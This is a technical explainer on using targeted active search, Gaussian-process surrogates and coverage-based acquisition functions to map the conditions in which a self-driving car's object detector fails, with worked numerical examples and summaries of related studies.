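# Active search for the conditions under which a self-driving car's object detector fails

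## What problem does targeted active search solve for a driving perception system?

Targeted active search is a way of testing a system when each test is expensive and the tester wants to find all the ways the system fails. A program picks the tests one at a time, using the results so far to choose the next. Targeted active search can be used to test a self-driving car's perception module, which turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a van thirty metres ahead or a cyclist on the right. The core of that module is usually a detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to draw a box around each object in a camera image.

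Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing late in the afternoon, with the sun behind them and five degrees above the horizon. Glare washes out part of the image, and the detector misses the pedestrian. From this one failure, an engineer can't tell whether the detector would also miss the pedestrian with the sun at eight or fifteen degrees, or whether distance matters. A repair that works at five degrees may leave the detector failing at some untested combination of sun height and distance. The engineer needs to know the whole range of conditions in which the miss happens.

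In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partial automation system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By the time NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had counted nine incidents, one of them fatal, in a fleet of about 2.4 million cars. The suspected defect covers whether the system recognises degraded visibility and warns the driver, as well as whether it misses objects. According to the car news site Carscoops, a review of Tesla's answers turned up further crashes in which the system lost track of a car ahead or "never detected a lead vehicle in its path." In July 2026 NHTSA was still asking Tesla for data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Crash reports arrive one at a time, from wherever crashes happen to occur, so relying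 on them to find the conditions in which a detector fails is slow and dangerous.

### Conditions, measurements and the target set

The tester treats the detector as a black box, running and measuring it without using its inner workings. The main reason, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), is that neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large to verify formally, although analysts can verify some properties of small ones.

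A test begins with a choice of conditions $x$, for example the sun's height, the distance to the pedestrian and the point at which the car brakes. All the available values of $x$ make up the parameter space $\mathcal{X}$. The tester then runs the simulation and gets back $y$, a short list of numbers that measure how badly the detector did, such as the share of video frames in which it missed the pedestrian. The possible values of $y$ make up the metric space $\mathcal{Y}$, also called the outcome or objective space. The simulator, detector and scoring together act as one unknown function $f$, so $y = f(x)$, apart from some noise.

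The share of frames in which the detector misses an object is a better measure of failure than a single miss, because one miss is unlikely to endanger the vehicle. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, trace the path from a triggering condition such as glare, through a missed detection, to a danger at the level of the vehicle, such as late braking. If the detector loses a car for one frame in a sudden glare, the tracking software downstream will very likely repair the gap, but it may not be able to repair a run of misses.

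Next the tester chooses a target set $S$ of outcomes to look for, usually every $y$ whose scores all pass fixed thresholds. The failure region is the set of parameters that produce those outcomes, $\{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in S\}$. The tester defines $S$ before running anything (for example, "the detector misses the pedestrian in at least half the frames"), but does not know the failure region at the start and has to search for it.

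Two more quantities complete the problem. The resolution $\delta$ is the distance below which two points count as the same finding, so near-identical failures don't count as separate discoveries. All the points within $\delta$ of a test form its coverage neighbourhood. The problem is hard because the test budget, the number of runs available to the tester, is limited. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) tested a detector from the widely used YOLO family in the driving simulator CARLA, with only three conditions and two failure scores. Even so, trying every combination of twenty settings per condition would take 8,000 runs, or about eleven months on one machine at an hour per run. In *Achieving Diversity in Objective Space for Sample-Efficient Search of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, Lee, Cheng and McCourt (2022) note that a single engineering simulation can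 easily take hours or days.

### The search loop

With a budget of perhaps a hundred runs, the tester has to make each one count. The standard procedure goes like this:

1. Run a handful of initial tests, spread over the parameter space.
2. Fit a surrogate to the results. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts $y$ for any untried $x$, together with how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Score a large number of candidate tests with an acquisition function $\alpha(x)$, which turns the surrogate's predictions into a single figure for how useful each test would be.
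4. Run the real simulation at the candidate with the highest score.
5. Add the new pair $(x, y)$ to the data, refit the surrogate, and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Only steps 1 and 4 run the compute-heavy simulator. The acquisition function determines what the search looks for, so replacing it changes the target without changing the rest of the loop. The loop also works the same way whether $S$ contains bad outcomes or good ones. Lee and colleagues used it to look for satisfactory engineering designs, with a nuclear fusion simulation as their real-world case.

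### What a Gaussian process predicts

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It rests on the assumption that similar conditions give similar scores, and a function called the kernel, $k(x, x')$, puts a number on the similarity. Before any tests, the model has a default guess $m$ for the score everywhere. After some tests it predicts, for each new $x$, a bell curve with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$:

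$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the vector of measured scores, $K$ contains the kernel values between the points already tested, $\mathbf{k}$ contains those between the new point and the tested ones, $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The predicted mean starts at the default and moves towards the results of nearby tests, while the variance shrinks from its full value near points already tested.

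In a toy example, the only condition is the sun's height, and the score is the share of frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a failure. The default guess is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is no noise, and the correlation between scores at two sun heights $d$ degrees apart is $e^{-d^2/200}$ (0.88 at five degrees apart, 0.61 at ten, 0.14 at twenty). The tester has run two simulations, and the detector missed the pedestrian in 80% of frames with the sun at 5° and in 20% with the sun at 25°. The formulas then give the following predictions for three untried heights.

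| Sun height | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.70 | 0.08 | 99% |
| 15° | 0.51 | 0.12 | 52% |
| 45° | 0.37 | 0.20 | 25% |

Testers with different goals would choose different rows. A test at 10° would almost certainly produce a failure, but one close to a failure the tester has already found. At 15°, a failure is about as likely as not, and the result would help show where the failures stop. The two tests provide almost no information about 45°, so the 25% prediction there is close to the model's default and mostly reflects a lack of data.

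The figures in that table depend heavily on the similarity assumption. If the correlation decays about three times faster ($e^{-d^2/18}$), the chance of failure at 10° drops from 99% to about 50% with the same two results. Software usually estimates the rate of decay from the tests, and with a dozen tests the estimate can be poor. Surrogates of this kind work poorly when a detector fails in one narrow range of conditions between two good results.

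When there are several failure scores, the simplest approach is to fit one independent Gaussian process per score, as Lee and colleagues do.

### Four aims that look alike

Testers run searches like this for quite different reasons, and people often read the result of one as if it answered another. Corso and colleagues define three tasks. In the notation above, with $p(x)$ for how probable the conditions $x$ are on real roads, they come out as:

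- **Falsification**, or finding one failure: any $x$ with $f(x) \in S$. One low-sun miss settles it.
- **Most-likely failure analysis**: the $x$ that maximises $p(x)$ among those with $f(x) \in S$. A sun height of 12° might win over 2°, even though the detector does worse at 2°, if cars meet it more often.
- **Failure probability estimation**: $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \in S\}]$ with $x$ drawn from $p$, that is, how often the detector fails across the conditions that cars actually meet.

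Targeted active search serves a fourth aim, mapping the failure region. The tester wants a set of failures spread widely enough that no sizeable part of the target is further than $\delta$ from all of them. The tester can measure this distance between test conditions or between failure scores; Li and colleagues look for coverage in the space of outcomes.

These aims overlap a little. Corso and colleagues describe falsification as useful for finding regions where a system can operate safely, and fifty counterexamples from fifty different conditions make a crude map of where it fails. But a falsifier may stop at the first counterexample, or return fifty versions of it, and still meet the definition. Purely random search can meet it too, although Corso and colleagues point out that it can be inefficient when failures are rare. If the system fails in one condition out of 10,000, random testing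 takes about 10,000 runs on average to find the first failure.

Confusing a map of failure conditions with a failure rate is the more dangerous mistake. A search that finds forty failures in a hundred tests was targeting failures, so 40% is not an estimate of how often the detector fails in traffic. Estimating that would require $p(x)$, the distribution of scenes in traffic, which the search doesn't use. A failure rate also doesn't show which conditions cause the failures. A developer who knows only that the detector fails once in 10,000 scenes can't tell whether the cause is a single weakness in low sun or five unrelated weaknesses, or how many things to repair.

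A tester can also map a region by tracing its boundary. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this in CARLA for a driving controller that performs manoeuvres such as the J-turn. Each condition is divided into ordered levels. Where two results along an edge of the space disagree, the search keeps testing between them until the disagreement lies between adjacent levels, which locates the boundary there. This takes few tests if the region is one solid block. The paper acknowledges that nonlinear effects can create peaks and dips inside the space, which a search of its corners alone would miss.

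A map built from finitely many tests cannot establish what happens in the untested conditions between them, except where the surrogate's assumptions hold. The same doubt applies to a system as a whole. In a blog post on the survey, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure a tester can be that a system is safe after finding no failures.

### Why the worst case is not enough

Bayesian optimisation is the best-known use of the loop. It looks for the single input $x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$ that maximises an unknown function $f$. If $f$ is a failure score, $x^*$ is the worst case. The Stanford AI Lab post includes Bayesian optimisation among the methods that researchers have used successfully to find failures. It suits falsification because a search that moves towards the highest score will tend to cross the failure threshold on the way.

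Climbing towards the worst failure is a handicap when the goal is to map failures. In the sun example, an optimiser would soon concentrate its runs around 5° to determine whether the detector misses 80% or 83% of frames. It would tend to neglect a separate failure that peaks at 60%, even if that failure had a different cause. Lee and colleagues plotted this behaviour on a test problem with several objectives. Bayesian optimisation clustered its tests tightly in both the parameter space and the metric space, while a search that rewarded spread over the parameter space spread its tests out there.

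Even with more than one failure score, an optimiser searches for only part of $S$. With two scores there is usually no single worst case, so the optimiser looks for the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of $S$, where an outcome could not get worse on one score without getting milder on the other. A pedestrian whom the detector misses in 60% of frames is in serious danger, but that outcome may lie well inside the edge, and the optimiser isn't designed to record it.

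A tester could patch this by penalising any candidate close to a failure already found and continuing the optimisation. That might work tolerably well, but the tester would then be searching, in a makeshift way, for coverage instead of the worst case.

### From finding many failures to finding different ones

The idea of rewarding a search for everything it finds, not only for its best find, comes from active search. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) builds on a preliminary account from the year before. It starts with a finite collection of items, a few of which are targets, but which ones is unknown. The targets might be fraudulent transactions in a ledger or compounds that would make a drug. Checking an item costs money, and the utility of a search is the number of targets it has found when the budget runs out.

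That goal was unusual, because most work on data selection aimed to produce an accurate model. Garnett and colleagues point out that a search can do very well by their measure while its model remains uncertain or wrong over large parts of the domain. They also distinguish active search from active surveying, which estimates the proportion of items that are targets. Collecting failures differs from estimating a failure rate in much the same way.

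With one test left, the best policy for active search is to pick the item most likely to be a target. With more left, a less greedy choice can find more targets, as Garnett and colleagues show with an example of three points. The following version adapts their example to driving and adds numbers. Suppose a tester has two runs and three simulations to choose from. Two show the same street with the sun at 12° and at 13°, and they either both fail, with probability 0.3, or both pass. The third, an unrelated scene in fog, fails with probability 0.4. The greedy plan is to run the fog scene and then one street scene, which gives an expected 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 failures. The better plan is to start with a street scene. If it fails, the tester runs the other, which is certain to fail too; if it passes, the tester runs the fog scene. This plan gives an expected 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 failures.

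Garnett and colleagues proved that a policy that looks more steps ahead can outperform a shorter-sighted one by an arbitrarily large factor on some problems. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

But the clever plan's extra failures come from testing the second twin, whose result the tester already knew. If the twins count as one finding, the greedy plan is better. It finds 0.7 distinct failures on average, while the clever plan finds 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. In a fraud investigation the second twin would represent additional money, but it is of almost no use to an engineer repairing a detector.

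Targeted active search fits the utility to the engineer's problem by measuring coverage instead of counting hits. The tester specifies a target set $S$ in terms of measured scores, and the utility is how much of $S$ the search covers at resolution $\delta$. *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026) states the goal as a small, diverse set of outcomes that covers $S$ with as few evaluations as possible, and treats any two outcomes within the resolution (which it writes as $r$) as effectively redundant. In the version that Li and colleagues study, the value of a new outcome depends on what the search has already covered, so a failure that would have been valuable on the third run can add almost nothing on the thirtieth. An acquisition function such as expected coverage improvement, which Malkomes and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore has to weigh the chance that the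 detector will fail a test against how much that failure would add to those already found.

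## What counts as a detector failure, and how is it measured?

The failure scores steer a targeted search, so if the tester picks poor scores, the search will spend a lot of computing time collecting the wrong scenes. The raw data are easy to get in a simulator, which records the true position of every object. The tester compares those positions with the detector's boxes. Each box comes with a class label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should reflect how likely the detection is to be correct.

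A detector's box rarely fits an object exactly, so the tester needs a rule for when the two match. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit, and testers often require at least 0.5. A true object without a matching box counts as a miss, and a box without a matching object counts as a false detection, such as a nonexistent pedestrian that might make the car brake unnecessarily. Both counts depend on the confidence cutoff. Lowering it reduces misses but usually increases false detections.

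Average precision (AP) sums up performance over all cutoffs. The tester ranks the boxes of one class from most to least confident and goes down the list. After $k$ boxes, the precision $P_k$ is the share of those boxes that are correct, and the recall $R_k$ is the share of true objects found so far. Then

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over the classes.

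### Why average precision jumps

In a hypothetical image with two pedestrians, the detector draws a good box around one, with confidence 0.9. Its box for the other has confidence 0.6 and is the right size, 30 pixels wide, but it drifts sideways as the light gets worse.

| Drift of the second box | Overlap | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 pixels | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 pixels | 0.50 | 1.0 |
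| 11 pixels | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 20 pixels | 0.20 | 0.5 |

When the second box's shift grows from 10 to 11 pixels, the box stops counting as a match and AP falls by half. If that box had been the more confident of the two, AP would have dropped to 0.25, because the ranking would start with a false detection.

This sudden drop in scores makes the search harder. A Gaussian process fitted to the first three rows, which have identical scores, will predict the same score for the next row, although the detector is one pixel from failure. Once there are results on both sides of the drop, the model must either smooth it into a slope that doesn't exist or allow scores to change quickly everywhere, which makes its predictions less certain for all untested conditions.

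How much this matters depends on how many objects go into the score. In a clip with hundreds of objects, losing one box barely changes AP, and the many small steps can approximate a smooth change. The share of frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian also changes in steps, but over 100 frames each step is only one percentage point. The problem is worst for short clips and single images.

### A continuous substitute

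Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Detection* (2025), ran into this problem with detectors that combine pictures from several cameras and place the objects on an overhead map. They worked with nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, whose scoring matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by overlap. A prediction counts if it lies within a threshold $\tau$ of the true object, so the jump is still there. Their replacement adds up the distances themselves:

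$$L = \sum_{v=1}^{V} \min\big(\min D(\hat{y}^{v}, y_v),\ \tau\big).$$

Here $y_v$ is one of the $V$ true objects, $\hat{y}^{v}$ is the set of predicted boxes with the same class label, and $D$ gives the distance from each of those boxes to the true object. Suppose $\tau$ is 2 metres and the nearest predictions to three cars are 0.3, 1.5 and 6 metres off. The detector has matched two cars, and $L$ is 0.3 + 1.5 + 2 = 3.8. If the second prediction is 1.9 metres off instead, the detector still matches two cars, but $L$ rises to 4.2. $L$ can therefore show progress towards a failure before the number of matches changes.

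Because of the cap at $\tau$, the search gains nothing by pushing an already missed car further away. But $L$ ignores confidence, and it doesn't change when the detector reports a car in an empty lane, so a tester who cares about needless braking would need a second score. $L$ can also still jump if a box disappears instead of drifting.

Wang and colleagues used $L$ to search for the most damaging colour shifts, motion blur and geometric distortions (scaling and shifting the image). Their optimiser, SimpleDIRECT, simplifies a 1993 method called DIRECT. It runs the detector at the centre of the parameter space, cuts the space into thirds along its longest sides, runs the detector at the centres of the new pieces, and keeps cutting the promising ones. When too many pieces qualify, it ranks each by the score at its centre plus half its width times the steepest slope measured nearby, a rough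 estimate of how high the score might get inside that piece. It also keeps the largest piece on the list so that big unexplored areas still get searched.

In a comparison on five video frames, each method could run the detector up to 2,000 times. One version of the PETR detector matched 38.4 objects per frame on clean images. Using scaling and shifting, random search reduced that to 19.6 and SimpleDIRECT to 14.4. On colour shifts, Bayesian optimisation reduced it to 19.8, compared with 23.2 for SimpleDIRECT, but took 55 minutes while SimpleDIRECT took under ten. Most of the extra time was spent fitting the Gaussian process, which would hardly matter if each test took an hour.

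The substitute, $L$, tracked the number of matches closely, though not perfectly. For colour shifts on the same detector, plain DIRECT reached a higher $L$ than a fixed shift at full strength (45.9 against 43.4) but left slightly more objects matched (24.0 against 23.4). It is therefore worth searching with $L$, which is smooth, and then checking the results by counting matches.

Wang and colleagues then tested ten detectors. BEVDet, which had held up well against random image corruptions in earlier work, fell from an mAP of 0.30 to zero under all three kinds of distortion. PolarFormer was the most robust. One version fell from 0.37 to 0.28 under colour shifts and to 0.15 under scaling and shifting. These are worst cases, since the optimiser could apply a different distortion to each camera and change it every frame, which real weather and lens faults don't do.

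### From scores to a target set

After choosing a score, the tester has to decide how bad it must be to count as a failure. If there are several scores, the tester also has to decide whether a scene must fail on all of them or just one, which is easy to overlook.

Suppose the scores are the shares of frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian and a car ahead, and both thresholds are 0.5.

| Scene | Pedestrian missed | Car missed | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
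|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 90% | 0% | no | yes |
| Dusk, both far away | 60% | 60% | yes | yes |
| Dark car in shade | 10% | 80% | no | yes |

The "and" rule, $S = \{y : y_1 \ge 0.5 \text{ and } y_2 \ge 0.5\}$, excludes the low-sun scene, which is probably the most dangerous of the three. A search under that rule could cover all of $S$ without revealing that the detector misses nearly all pedestrians in low sun.

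The rule also changes where the search goes. Suppose the surrogate gives a candidate test a 50% chance of passing the first threshold and a 10% chance of passing the second, and treats the scores as independent. The chance of a hit is then 5% under "and" and 55% under "or". But if both scores run from 0 to 1, the "or" rule targets three quarters of the metric space and the "and" rule a quarter, so covering the "or" region at the same resolution takes more tests.

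Joining two failure scores with "and" makes sense when both measure the same failure. For example, requiring a long run of missed frames as well as a high total filters out harmless flicker. For separate failures, such as a missed pedestrian and a missed car, the safer default is to join the scores with "or", or to search for each failure separately.

The thresholds are often arbitrary, since nothing physical happens when the share of missed frames passes 50%. Thresholds based on driving are easier to justify. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts a near miss when the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds, and an unavoidable failure when avoiding the crash would take braking of more than 7.0 m/s², a limit based on the truck's peak braking. For example, a vehicle closing at 14 metres per second on an obstacle 20 metres ahead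 has 1.4 seconds left and needs to brake at 4.9 m/s², so this is a near miss. At 12 metres it would need to brake at 8.2 m/s², which counts as an unavoidable failure.

### Good scores and dangerous driving

Detection scores can be a very poor measure of that kind of danger, as Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) showed in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They searched for errors in the detector's output that kept the detection score as high as possible while making the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, break a driving rule, for instance by colliding.

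Their search first deleted one vehicle at a time from the list of objects passed to the planner, to find which deletions caused a crash, and then narrowed each of those deletions to roughly the shortest stretch of time that still caused one. Next, it put detections back at random, with small errors in position and angle, and kept a change only if the detection score rose and the planner still failed. They ran this search on two planners in five CARLA scenarios, after tuning the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario produced no collisions.

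The search found failures in all five scenarios. They were measured with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors such as those in position and orientation, and where 1 is perfect. The refined errors scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The most striking case, a left turn across traffic, scored 0.98, with one missed detection, 389 correct ones and an average position error of 6 centimetres. Most of the attacks scored above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a strong detector that uses cameras and laser scanners, achieved on real recordings. Failures were harder to cause in simple lane following, which had the lowest scores.

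A natural fix is to penalise long runs of missed detections, since the tracking software can bridge short ones. Sadeghi and colleagues tried such a score, but it didn't help much. The search replaced missed detections with small position errors, and the planners still failed at scores of 0.88 to 0.98.

The study shows that a high detection score doesn't rule out a crash, but its results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen on the road. Under a statistical model of BEVFusion's mistakes, the errors were fairly likely, but when Sadeghi and colleagues changed them slightly at random, most soon stopped causing failures. Dangerous errors seem to occur in small clusters among harmless ones with much the same score, and nobody can compute their total probability. The team also wrote the errors straight into the list of objects, so there is no evidence that any particular sun angle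 would make a detector produce them.

The mismatch runs the other way too. A detector that misses a parked car on the far side of a junction has failed by any detection metric, but the car's path may not go anywhere near it. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a measure that separates the cases. Let $A$ be the risk of the planned path in the scene as the car perceives it, and $B$ its risk in a plausible corrected version of the scene. Both are random, because other road users might do various things. The relative scenario risk is

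$$\Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta),$$

the probability that the corrected scene is dangerous given that the perceived one looks acceptable. They set the threshold $\theta$ near the top of the range of risks in the perceived scene, for example at its 99th percentile. A cut-in that the car has perceived correctly raises $A$ and $B$ alike, so it doesn't set off an alarm about perception.

Antonante and colleagues tested their method on 100 hand-designed scenarios in nuPlan, a driving dataset with a simulator. In 35 of these the car failed to detect an obstacle, and in 20 of the 35 the obstacle wasn't on the car's path. The method's F1 score, which balances missed dangers against false alarms, was double that of the best rival, and its alarms came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average. The test was easier than real driving, though, because they made the corrected scenes by adding a little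 noise to the ground truth, which a car on the road doesn't have.

A tester with a simulator does have it, and so could compute something like this measure for every offline run and search for misses that endanger the car. This would require adding a planner and a model of other road users to the test. The results would then depend on the planner, since a miss that is harmless with one may be fatal with another. Detection scores are still useful for finding where the detector itself is weak, but they shouldn't be the only basis for saying which weaknesses are dangerous.

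### Failures that need a judge

Some failures can't be reduced to a formula. A simulator can show that the detector missed a pedestrian, but it can't directly show whether the light or the distance was the cause, which an engineer needs to know to fix the problem. In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore add an expert to the search loop. The expert, who they say can be a human or a language model, assesses the failure after each test. The assessments go into a probabilistic surrogate model, and an active learning rule picks the next test to find different kinds of failures.

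Parashar and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with a YOLO detector and found failures they attributed to bad lighting, large distance or both. The judge was GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, which worked from lists of detected objects and captions of the scene. The team also tested the method on a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block into place, where it separated failures caused by gaps in the training data from those caused by the limits of the arm's joints. Only the former call for more training data, and the team used one of the failures it found to repair the arm's control policy with better demonstrations.

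A judge's mistakes harm a search more than its error rate suggests. Suppose 20 of 100 tests are true failures and the judge is right 90% of the time on failures and passes alike. It will flag 18 real failures and 8 false ones, so almost a third of the reported failures are wrong. A search that rewards coverage will also treat the area around a false failure as explored, and may steer away from a real failure nearby. Independent mistakes tend to average out as tests accumulate, but the surrogate will learn a consistent bias, such as attributing failures to the light whenever a caption contains the word "dusk", as if it were a property of the detector.

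Wrong verdicts about causes can also misdirect the repair. *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data* (2025) describes using a language model that handles both images and text to group failure logs by their likely causes. Engineers then use the groups to decide which new training data to collect, so a wrong cause could lead them to collect the wrong data. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's error rate on the task at hand by having people check a random sample of its verdicts, including passes.

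In a simulator, the tester can also check the cause of a failure without a judge. The tester reruns the failed scene with the sun higher and everything else unchanged. If the detector now finds the pedestrian, the light mattered. A second run with the pedestrian closer tests whether distance mattered. Each run takes an hour, which is too long to do this for every failure, but the tester can do it for a few and compare the results with the judge's explanations to see whether those explanations are reliable.

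## How does a coverage objective choose the next test?

Once the failure scores and thresholds are set, a coverage objective ranks each candidate simulation by how much of the failure region it would cover that earlier tests have not. The standard rule of this kind, expected coverage improvement (ECI), comes from a manufacturing problem.

Cheng, Malkomes and McCourt described that problem in *Constraint active search for experimental design* (2020). Their example was glass whose surface has microscopic cones to reduce reflections. The 3D printer could not reproduce a cone's dimensions exactly, so the best design in simulation might be mediocre once printed. A map of all the dimensions that keep reflections below fixed limits would be more useful to a manufacturer. To draw one, the researchers fitted surrogates to 500 earlier simulations and predicted the reflections of 10,000 random designs.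 The acceptable designs formed a fairly solid region, while those on the Pareto frontier were scattered across the parameter space.

Running the real simulator 10,000 times would have been impractical. A search with far fewer runs needs a utility function that rewards exploring the acceptable region, and Cheng and colleagues left its design as an open problem. *Beyond the Pareto Efficient Frontier* (Malkomes, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) proposed a utility function based on covered volume. The method is called constraint active search because the thresholds act as constraints on the scores.

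### Covered volume

Let $F$ be the failure region. (Malkomes and colleagues, whose targets are good designs instead, call the region $S$ and write $r$ for the resolution $\delta$.) The coverage neighbourhood of a set of tests $X$ is the union of the balls of radius $\delta$ around each test:

$$N_\delta(x) = \{x' \in \mathcal{X} : d(x, x') < \delta\}, \qquad N_\delta(X) = \bigcup_{x_i \in X} N_\delta(x_i).$$

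Here $d$ is a distance between conditions. The utility of a set of tests is the volume of the failure region inside that union:

$$u(X) = \text{Vol}\big(N_\delta(X) \cap F\big).$$

Volume means length when the tests vary one condition, such as the sun's height, and area when they vary two. Where balls overlap, the shared part counts only once, so a test right beside an earlier one adds little volume, however badly the detector does on it.

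$X$ contains every test, including those the detector passed. Suppose the detector passes a test at 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fails only between 0.24 and 0.28. With $\delta = 0.1$, the whole failing range lies within $\delta$ of the passed test, so $u$ counts it as covered although the tester has seen no failure there. Malkomes and colleagues assume that a design within $\delta$ of another gives no extra information about the region. This is reasonable for a printer with a known tolerance, but nothing guarantees that it holds for a detector.

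### The expected gain

The tester doesn't know $F$ and so can't compute $u$. ECI is the gain in $u$ that the surrogate predicts on average from a test at $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Vol}\big((N_\delta(x) \cap F) \setminus N_\delta(X)\big)\Big].$$

This looks hard to compute, because the average runs over every shape that $F$ might have. But the part of the new ball that no earlier test covers, $A(x) = N_\delta(x) \setminus N_\delta(X)$, depends only on where the tests are, and the tester knows that before running anything. The volume of the failures in $A(x)$ is an integral that counts 1 for each failing point and 0 for each passing one. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the expectation can move inside the integral:

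$$\alpha(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_{A(x)} \mathbb{1}\{f(x') \in S\}\,dx'\right] = \int_{A(x)} \Pr\big(f(x') \in S \mid \mathcal{D}\big)\,dx',$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data so far. ECI is therefore the chance of failure, added up over the uncovered part of the new ball. This holds even though failures at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so the tester needs only the surrogate's prediction at each point separately. (If the tester measures coverage on outcomes, the position of the new ball is itself uncertain and this shortcut is lost.)

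For one failure score with threshold $\tau$, the chance of a hit at a point is $\Phi\big((\mu - \tau)/\sigma\big)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the score's predicted mean and standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predicted mean one standard deviation above the threshold gives an 84% chance. For several scores, Malkomes and colleagues use the chance of a hit under the "and" rule, but the chance under the "or" rule could replace it.

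### A worked example

In an example with a single condition that ranges from 0 to 1, $\delta = 0.1$ and the tests are at 0.10 and 0.20. Together they cover the range from 0 to 0.30. The surrogate's predicted chance of failure then falls steadily from 92% at 0.30 to 8% at 0.60.

| Next test | New stretch | Length | Average chance of failure | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.0425 |
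| 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.1065 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.1280 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.1000 |

A test at 0.45 is worth more than twice as much as one at 0.25, although a failure is far less certain at 0.45. The best choice is 0.40, where the new ball just touches the covered stretch. If the test were any closer, the balls would overlap, and if it were any further away, the search would leave a gap where failures are likely.

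Malkomes and colleagues also define ECI for a space divided into separate points, as the sum of the failure chances at the points that the new ball adds. With points 0.01 apart, a test at 0.25 adds five points with an average failure chance of 0.85. The chances sum to 4.25, and multiplying by the spacing gives 0.0425 again. A test at 0.45 adds twenty points with an average chance of 0.5, which gives 0.10. Neither version counts the chance of failure at 0.25 itself when scoring that test, because 0.25 is already within reach of the test at 0.20.

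The same arithmetic can also lead the search to unexplored places. If the surrogate's default chance of failure is 25%, a test in an unexplored region has an ECI of about 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, slightly more than the test at 0.25. Once the search has covered the area around the known failures, these distant tests score highest. If the default is 1%, however, a distant test has an ECI of only 0.002, and the search will first fill even tiny gaps beside the known failures. ECI therefore leads to the least exploration when the surrogate's default chance of failure is low.

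### Computing it with several conditions

With three or more conditions, the uncovered part of a ball has an awkward shape, so the program estimates the integral by random sampling, known as Monte Carlo estimation:

1. Draw $n$ random points inside the ball around the candidate.
2. Assign zero to any point that lies outside the parameter space or within $\delta$ of an earlier test.
3. For each remaining point, compute the chance of failure from the surrogate.
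4. Average the $n$ values and multiply by the volume of the ball.

For the candidate at 0.25, the "ball" is the interval from 0.15 to 0.35, which has length 0.20. Of 200 random points, about 50 fall in the new quarter, with an average chance of 0.85. The estimate is 0.20 × (50 × 0.85)/200 = 0.0425, as before. The number of points in the new quarter typically varies by about six either way, an error of about 12%. This error is harmless when one candidate is clearly ahead, but it can reverse the order of two close candidates. Using the same pattern of random points around every candidate removes much of this noise from the comparison.

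Malkomes and colleagues describe a slightly different scheme, in which the program scatters one pool of points over the whole parameter space and adds up those that fall in the new part of each ball. With three conditions and $\delta = 0.1$, a ball fills about 0.4% of the space, so a pool of 10,000 points puts roughly 42 in each. With eight conditions, it would take about 25 million points to put one in each ball, a problem that sampling inside the ball avoids.

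ECI is available ready-made in BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimisation.

Early in a search, many candidates often have the same score, because few tests have been run and most candidates' balls don't overlap the region already covered. Malkomes and colleagues break these ties by picking the candidate furthest from all earlier tests.

### Many failures or well-spread failures

How well a search has done depends a good deal on the measure. One obvious measure is the number of positive samples, meaning tests that landed in the failure region. Another is the fill distance, the distance from the most isolated point of the failure region to its nearest test:

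$$\text{FILL}(X, F) = \sup_{x \in F}\ \min_{x_i \in X} d(x_i, x).$$

It equals the radius of the largest empty ball centred on a point of the region, so a smaller value is better.

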